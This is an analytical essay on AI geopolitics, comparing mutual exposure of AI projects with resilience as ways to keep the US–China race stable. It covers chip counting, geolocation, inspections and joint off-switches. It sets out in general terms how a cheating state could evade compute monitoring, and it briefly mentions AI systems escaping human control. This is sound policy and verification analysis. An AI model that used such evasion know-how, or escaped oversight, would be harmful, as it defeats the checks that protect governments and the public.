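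Abecassis also worries about what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to provoke a response. If each new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the last, 24 models make it about ten times as fast, but no single model crosses an obvious line.

Better spying would only partly solve this. Abecassis points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. A model designed to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Its abilities can also grow after training, as people find better ways to use it and connect it to tools. An inspector with full access to a laboratory might therefore honestly report that it was not near the line and still be wrong.

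Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. If that proved too short, states could use inspections to agree on earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. Abecassis also favours earlier red lines, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Those would be easier to monitor but would delay much of the good that advanced AI might do.

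Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has threatened to answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. It hasn't specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by bringing down the American power grid. Laws also work with vague standards, such as what is "reasonable".

These comparisons support part of the argument. A government can leave its response uncertain and still deter, and if it names an exact threshold, its rival may go right up to it. But in the cyberattack example, the main uncertainty is how the United States would respond. If the power grid failed across half the country, everyone would know something serious had happened. In AI, the United States and China may disagree about whether anything dangerous has happened. Courts settle such disagreements in law, but nobody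 has a similar role between the two countries.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to make vague red lines clearer. The two governments' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. If talks failed, using early sabotage as a warning would be risky when seven in ten alarms were false, because a company sabotaged despite doing nothing unusual would not know which line it was supposed to have crossed.

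### Whether chips would reveal a recursion

Counting chips would work better late in a recursion than at its start. Thousands of AI systems doing research and running experiments around the clock would need a lot of computing power, so a rival could probably notice them. But a small trial of whether AI can do research alone could go unnoticed among a company's ordinary work, and a rival that only counted chips would miss the first signs of success.

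Full autonomy may also come too late to serve as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists people, but that assistance could produce much of the acceleration before AI can do the research alone.

Better algorithms would make chips a less reliable indicator over time. If the number of chips needed to develop a given capability fell tenfold a year (an invented figure), a project that needed 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. A red line based on the size of a data centre would soon fail to cover projects it was meant to cover, which is a problem for the earlier red lines that Abecassis favours.

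Chip counts should still help identify the leader, because a company trying to be first can use efficiency gains to attempt something more ambitious. They are less useful for finding a state that is repeating the leader's work a year or two later. That state would not be the first to reach superintelligence, but it could still develop a dangerous system that might escape human control.

### What games can show

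No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI project on uncertain evidence, so analysts have used games to explore the choice. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams typically represent governments, such as China and the United States, and other actors in the AI race. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time.

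RAND's games include Breakwater, which explores the risks of instability in the AI rivalry between America and China, and a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, Two Moonshots, participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who thought reaching AGI first would give a country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

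That result is plausible and worrying. Normal procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to question the evidence. The participants most afraid of a missed breakthrough therefore favoured a response that would make false alarms harder to catch.

Games like these are good at revealing options and misunderstandings that analysts had not thought of. They are much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is, partly because the players know that no one will die if they choose badly. Even if every game were a fair test and three out of ten ended in an attack, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent.

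The design of a war game can affect the result as much as the players do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The states avoided war in the first round, and again in the second, after the organisers had given one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. The players chose their own aims in both rounds, and a game that told one side to win the dispute would test something different. Designers of games about AI face a similar choice, because telling players that superintelligence will bring total dominance assumes an answer to much of what MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about.

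### Whether MAIM or the race is to blame

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor observation and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that critics such as Arnold wrongly blame MAIM for them. Governments would fear each other's projects, misread the evidence and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think MAIM's proposals would reduce the danger by adding inspections, talks and an agreed escalation ladder.

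*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, supports the first half of this defence. It first models the race as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage even without a doctrine that calls for it. The incentives get worse when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes. The effect of repeated play is striking because it often makes cooperation easier in such games, by letting each side punish the other later. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes the growing risks of misuse and loss of control, which threaten both countries.

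In the model, the payoffs alone can lead to sabotage, but Root chose those payoffs, and real governments may see the race differently.

The defence also depends on whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation, since Hendrycks and his co-authors meant it as both. If MAIM describes what racing states will do anyway, then it includes false alarms and panicked attacks, and Arnold is right to count them against the prediction that it will keep the peace. If it is a set of policies, it is fairer to ask whether the race would be safer with them than without them.

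By that test, inspections differ from leaving AI projects exposed. Inspections that cut the rate of false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent would raise the share of true alarms in the example from 30 to 81 per cent. The race explains why alarms occur, but MAIM's advice against hardening projects makes a government more likely to act on them. With 200 at stake, a government should attack an exposed project if the chance that it is dangerous is above 25 per cent. If hardening cut the attack's chance of success from 80 to 30 per cent, that threshold would rise to 67 per cent, and an alarm that was only 30 per cent likely to be true would no longer justify an attack.

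Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that hardening is itself evidence of a bid for dominance. The strength of that evidence depends on how often harmless projects would harden too. If hardening were four times as common among projects near a breakthrough as among harmless ones, an alarm about a hardened project would be true 63 per cent of the time, slightly too seldom to justify an attack. If it were five times as common, the alarm would be true 68 per cent of the time, often enough to justify one.

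## Two ways to engineer stability: mutual exposure and resilience

How threatening a hardened data centre looks depends partly on whether governments have agreed to keep data centres exposed. Strategists disagree about whether governments should. Some favour mutual exposure, as under the ABM Treaty, which left cities undefended, and want AI projects to stay visible and easy to stop. Others favour resilience and take protected missiles as their model. They want AI systems and the society around them to be able to survive both an attack and a rival's breakthrough.

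### Exposure by agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja want stabilising measures to turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a more deliberate version. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction" (compute is the computing power that AI needs).

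Publishing the research would help with one of Arnold's problems, that satellites can photograph data centres but not algorithms. If everyone uses the same methods, the number of chips is a better guide to who is ahead. But a state with hidden chips would also have the best methods, so this version depends even more on an accurate count of chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, discusses rules based on a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors then have to verify the use of all computing power above it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement forbids undeclared training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

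| Hidden chips | Time needed to reach the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

Inspectors could tolerate losing track of 1,000 chips but not 100,000. In a country with five million AI chips, a count that was 98 per cent complete could still miss 100,000, enough for a cluster the size of xAI's first Colossus. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would lower the number of missing chips inspectors could tolerate, because 1,000 hidden chips could then do in 289 days what previously took them nearly eight years.

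### Tracking chips

Because so few factories make chips, inspectors could record each new one as it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says it is. It would be harder to count the chips that companies bought before anyone kept such records, including smuggled ones. China also makes its own chips, which a count based on TSMC's output would miss.

A trusted server can help verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that uses this kind of timing, so the technique is close to practical use for exported chips whose buyers cooperate. It is much less mature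 as a check on a government that has the chips in its own buildings and years to tamper with them, and it doesn't show what a chip is computing.

*How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips. It leaves open whether consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors could also be used to break an agreement, and it does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

### Checking what the chips are doing

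*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would put continuous verification inside declared data centres. Inspectors would measure power use, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls during the day.

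The draft also lists physical restrictions. Limiting the speed of the connections between chips would make large-scale training hard while still letting small groups of chips answer users' questions. Limiting numerical precision would separate AI, which mostly uses low-precision numbers, from scientific work that needs high precision.

A determined cheat has ways to evade both measurements and restrictions. Methods such as DiLoCo, which let distant sites train a model together with little communication, would still work if connection speeds were limited. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results, most of the computing goes into running the model, which looks much like serving customers. Under the draft, a technical body would develop better ways to monitor chips, which suggests that much of the necessary technology does not exist yet.

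Where monitoring falls short, the draft requires owners to switch the chips off and inspectors to verify that they stay off. This is the most mature measure because it needs only a seal and a power meter. It also gives up the most value, because nobody can use the chips while they are off.

Cryptography might allow a less drastic check. A chip could sign a record of how much computing it had done and what kind, without disclosing the model or the data. Commercial chips already have related features, which protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. But in October 2025 academic researchers defeated the protections in leading processors using cheap equipment and physical access to the machines. A state cheating on a treaty would have unrestricted physical access.

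### Limits on hardening and joint off-switches

An agreement to keep AI projects exposed would also have to limit how well states protect them. It might require large training clusters to stand above ground, away from cities, at a small number of declared sites without air defences. Existing satellites could check these rules, since they can detect excavation and missile batteries. Other measures that would help a project survive sabotage can't be detected this way, including better cybersecurity, spare chips in a warehouse and a copy of a half-trained model in another country. The United States and China have not agreed on any such limits, and the UAE is considering adding protection instead.

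A joint off-switch would let governments stop a project without bombing or hacking it. Manufacturers could design chips that shut down unless they receive a new digital licence every 30 days. If each licence needed signatures from both the US and Chinese governments, either government could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. A switch that worked only when both governments agreed to use it would protect each country from extortion by the other, but it would be useless against a state that was determined to continue.

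The switch could also halt both countries' training at once. A government that pressed it would then not gain on its rival, so it would be much less tempted to attack a harmless project. The leader would keep its lead, and the state behind would know that the gap had stopped growing. But a state with hidden chips could press the switch and continue training in secret, so this design still depends on the chip count.

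Governments are far from accepting anything of the kind. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in its H20 chip, and the company answered that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. Fear of such controls is reasonable, because chips that train models also run services for banks and hospitals, and a fault or a stolen key might shut down two economies at once.

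### The difficulty of proving that nothing is there

Inspections can prove that a forbidden training run took place, but they can do little to prove that none did. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this with the talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the talks turned to on-site inspections. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not expert calculations. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

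The difference between three and seven inspections mattered more or less depending on how many secret tests one expected the other side to conduct. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and inspectors choose at random which to investigate. If one is a secret test, three inspections have a 6 per cent chance of catching it and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of catching at least one rise to 50 and 81 per cent. AI training is closer to the second case, since a large run lasts for weeks or months and inspectors have many opportunities to catch it.

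That advantage disappears if the inspectors don't know where to go. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that a cheating rival would be equally likely to use a declared site or a secret one. If perfect inspections of every declared site found nothing, the estimate would fall only to 5.3 per cent (0.05/0.95), and repeating them would not lower it further. In the earlier illustration of MAIM's escalation ladder, a government found covert sabotage worthwhile whenever its rival's chance of success was above 5 per cent. If a secret project were sure to succeed, clean inspections of every declared site would therefore not quite be enough to prevent sabotage.

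Daley works through an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above an agreed size. Companies would keep records that show any tampering, and a jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access when something didn't match. The two countries could still develop AI as fast as they liked. They would only have to warn each other, which is a smaller concession than accepting a cap.

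Daley worries most that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but reveals more secrets, while restricting access leaves doubts that opponents at home can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps them infer from the same records things the inspected country never meant to reveal. He draws here on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war.

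Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on states being able to exploit each other's weaknesses. An inspector's map of a data centre would make the threat of sabotage more credible, but it would also make a surprise attack easier, and the inspecting country would have both uses in mind.

Daley also points out that the leader in a race has little reason to join the agreement if it expects a lasting advantage from winning, since warning its rival would reduce that advantage. A state that expects to lose might welcome the agreement. In late 2026, the United States is therefore the harder country to persuade, unless it comes to doubt that its lead would last.

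### The AGI Rideout Strategy

Frelinger and Mueller see those expectations as the main source of danger. They argue that an all-out race towards AGI, driven by the belief that the first state to get there will hold an overwhelming and enduring advantage, poses serious risks for the United States. Their alternative, AGI Rideout, is meant to prevent AI from causing a war without interrupting American progress. They present it as a way to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, not as a plan to win the race or slow it down. Its two main parts are making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

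Frelinger and Mueller take their model from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A country that can absorb an attack has less need to act on a doubtful warning. They extend this idea from surviving an attack to surviving a rival's success. A state that could find a counter to each new weapon within months would not have to treat a rival's first AGI as the end of its independence.

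*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, reports that Frelinger and Mueller argue a sprint to AGI relies on five assumptions: the United States will get there first, the benefits will arrive quickly, rivals won't attack in the meantime, the advantage will last, and society will cope with the disruption. If each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being right, and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They may well be linked, which would change the figure, but a strategy that needs all five is fragile.

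The same review lists measures including hardening, dispersal, redundancy, protection for key staff and AI-enabled defences. It also mentions two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up the search for countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses. The reviewer doubts the claim that all this would be "relatively low-cost", because it would divert engineers and computing power during a race.

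Both may be right about different measures. Backup copies and spare capacity are cheap, and many companies want them anyway. Moving the largest training sites underground would make them considerably more expensive and perhaps add a year or two to construction. Protecting the power grid would cost more than either, but it would be worth doing to guard against storms and ordinary criminals even if AGI never arrived.

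A more basic objection in the review is that a country may not be able to withstand a rival's AI that keeps improving itself. A nuclear weapon does the same damage next year as this year. If a rival's AI got ten times better while the defender was still building a counter to the previous version, surviving the first attack would only postpone defeat. Resilience is therefore most useful when progress is slow enough for the defender to adapt, which is also when a lead is least dangerous.

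### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr openly accepts this dependence. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and often to take years to produce practical results, because scientists must still test discoveries and factories must still make things. No single moment would then give one country complete dominance. He thinks a more likely danger is a long series of separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control, most of which would not involve the other great power.

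His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against threats both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather much better intelligence on AI abroad. It would keep investing so that it never fell far behind. Most important, it would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI industry to make the industry hard to disable. It would also prepare the rest of society to keep working through disruptions.

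Mazarr argues that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on each side's inability to carry out a successful first strike. This is correct in theory, but in practice both superpowers kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability. Mazarr acknowledges some of this, but says that political leaders always recognised that large nuclear strikes would be futile.

Mazarr's analogy is imperfect because Cold War stability depended on exposed societies as well as protected weapons, whereas he wants to protect both the AI industry and society. A country that no cyberattack could hurt might feel freer to launch one. Nuclear arsenals limit this danger because both countries would remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation, but the danger would grow if either side thought AI could also protect it from nuclear missiles.

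Stability then depends on whether an early lead lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes first-mover gains that fade from those that reinforce themselves, and acknowledges that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that favour self-reinforcing gains. If a lead in AI speeds up the research that extends it, the state that is behind would be increasingly tempted to break a promise not to attack.

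### How a slower country could come out ahead

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the first country to reach advanced AI may lose its lead even if nobody attacks it. Drawing on Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems, he expects AI agents to cause more such accidents. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of using it and suffer the damage it does.

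He describes four futures, ranging from one where AI accidents are like occasional small fires to one where they are like a firestorm that destroys far more than AI produces. In the two middle futures, costs are slightly below or slightly above benefits, and a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower than the winner's can start later and still overtake it.

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the winner 90 a year, so the winner gains 10. The runner-up starts three years later, but its costs are 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. Its total gain passes the winner's a little under ten years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are instead 103, it loses 3 a year, while the runner-up, with costs of 97.85, gains 2.15.

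But if the winner loses only 20 a year to AI, it gains a net 80 a year to the runner-up's 81, and the runner-up needs 243 years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience is less critical in the mildest future. His argument also assumes that the winner doesn't use its head start to hold the runner-up back. It is therefore a good answer to a government that fears falling behind economically, but not to one that fears being disarmed.

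Jackson is more concerned with accidents and misuse than with sabotage. Still, a government that believed him would have less reason to attack a rival that was about to win the sprint, because winning might cause the rival serious problems.

### Attacking now or later

Resilience can make an attack on an AI project less likely to work. It can also protect the rest of society, which gives a government less to fear from a rival's success, and this may matter more. In the earlier example, a government that expected to lose 200 from its rival's success attacked if the chance of that success was above 25 per cent. If better defences at home reduced the expected loss to 60, it would attack only if the chance was above 83 per cent, even though the rival's data centre was as exposed as before.

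Exposure does not reduce the immediate gain from attacking, since it depends on attacks being able to succeed. The best argument for it is that it reduces the fear of waiting. A government that knows it can still stop its rival next month has no need to attack today, and can use the time to check a doubtful report. If the rival is building underground, the government may conclude that it must act now or never, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja regard hardening as a threat. The argument fails, however, if an intelligence recursion could finish between one inspection and the next.

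In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how long such waiting should last. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Inspections would reduce the uncertainty that worries Kreps without speeding up the race, which is a reason to favor them whichever design a government prefers.

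Another difference is that a country can build resilience on its own, but mutual exposure requires its rival to take part. A country can back up its models, protect its power grid and train hospital staff to work offline without anyone's permission. But a government that left its own projects open to sabotage while its rival's were buried underground would only make itself easier to attack, and a joint off-switch would have to cover the other country's chips as well.

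But a state that acts alone can't control how others interpret its actions. The blog review of AGI Rideout warns that Beijing might read American hardening as preparation for a breakout. Protecting a hospital's computers is unlikely to give that impression, because a state wouldn't need to do it to dominate the world. Burying the country's largest training cluster is more ambiguous, and burying it in secret looks worse. Mazarr would accompany protection with public assurances, and Karl Mueller also lists reassurance, along with protection and threats, as a way to avert an attack. But Mazarr also recommends hiding parts of the AI industry, which would make those assurances harder to check.

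### While only one side is protected

If both countries become resilient, neither has much to gain by attacking. But becoming resilient takes years, and one side will probably be protected first. Ellsberg's critical risk, the chance of being attacked above which a country does better by striking first, shows what might happen during the transition.

Suppose that peace is worth 0 to each state, and that a state that is attacked loses 100 if its AI infrastructure is exposed and 30 if it is protected. A state that strikes first loses 10, whether or not the victim strikes back. Assume also that each state runs its means of sabotage in the same data centres as its AI project, so the victim has a 20 per cent chance of striking back if its infrastructure was exposed and a 90 per cent chance if it was protected.

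| Situation of the government deciding | Value of striking first | Value of being struck | Critical risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides exposed | −30 | −100 | 30 per cent |
| It is protected, its rival is exposed | −16 | −30 | 53 per cent |
| It is exposed, its rival is protected | −100 | −100 | 100 per cent |
| Both sides protected | −37 | −30 | No chance is high enough |

Protecting one side raises the critical risk for both, because the protected government has less to lose by waiting and the exposed one has nothing to gain by attacking. By this measure, protecting only one side is safer than protecting neither.

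The measure treats peace as equally good in every row, so it leaves out the motive that matters most at this stage. Suppose the exposed government believes that its rival, once protected, will race ahead and dominate it, a loss of 60. Striking before the protection is finished means a loss of 30, so the government should strike even if it is certain that its rival has no plans to attack. Striking afterwards would mean a loss of 100, so the government would have to accept domination. The danger is therefore greatest while the protection is being built, and the motive for striking is preventive rather than preemptive.

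A country could shorten that period by protecting everything quickly, but that would look more like preparing for a breakout. It could instead start with measures that don't make its frontier projects harder to stop. It could also offer its rival the same methods. Schelling similarly once suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system.

The results in the table depend on the means of sabotage being in the data centres. If they are somewhere safe, the victim has a 90 per cent chance of striking back even when its AI project is exposed. In the first row, the value of striking first then falls to −100, the critical risk rises to 100 per cent, and exposure is stable against fear of attack without any hardening. A government could therefore get much of the benefit of resilience just by moving its means of retaliation out of its training sites.

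### Combining the two

That suggests combining the two approaches. Countries would protect hospitals, banks, power grids and military command as well as possible, but train their most advanced models at a few sites where rivals could inspect the training and, if necessary, stop it. The protection would help society survive a rival's breakthrough or an accident, and the inspections would mean governments didn't have to guess what rivals were training underground.

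Several proposals include parts of this approach. RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, would have the United States prepare society for disruption by AI, gain visibility into computing power at home and abroad, and build the technology to verify possible agreements. The strategy is meant to keep options open under uncertainty, so it would fund inspection tools without committing the country to inspections. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, pair a domestic AI ecosystem with a global security architecture that would keep competitors stable enough for countries to build that ecosystem. Neither proposal would require states to leave frontier training open to sabotage. *AI 2040* does propose that kind of exposure, but as the basis of a whole international order rather than as one half of a compromise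 with resilience.

The mixed arrangement would have to keep protected computers from doing the work of inspected ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often identical, so monitoring one means intruding on the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, through distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols that others could verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

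The same idea could separate protected services from frontier training. Suppose a country has one million chips at inspected training sites and two million in protected data centres that serve hospitals, banks and the public. If it could switch the protected chips to training, it would triple the computing power of its AI project as soon as it shut the inspectors out. To prevent this, the protected chips would need connections too slow for large-scale training, or some other limit that took a long time to remove. A limit that took six months to remove would give a rival six months' warning, if inspectors could visit the protected sites often enough to check that it was still in place.
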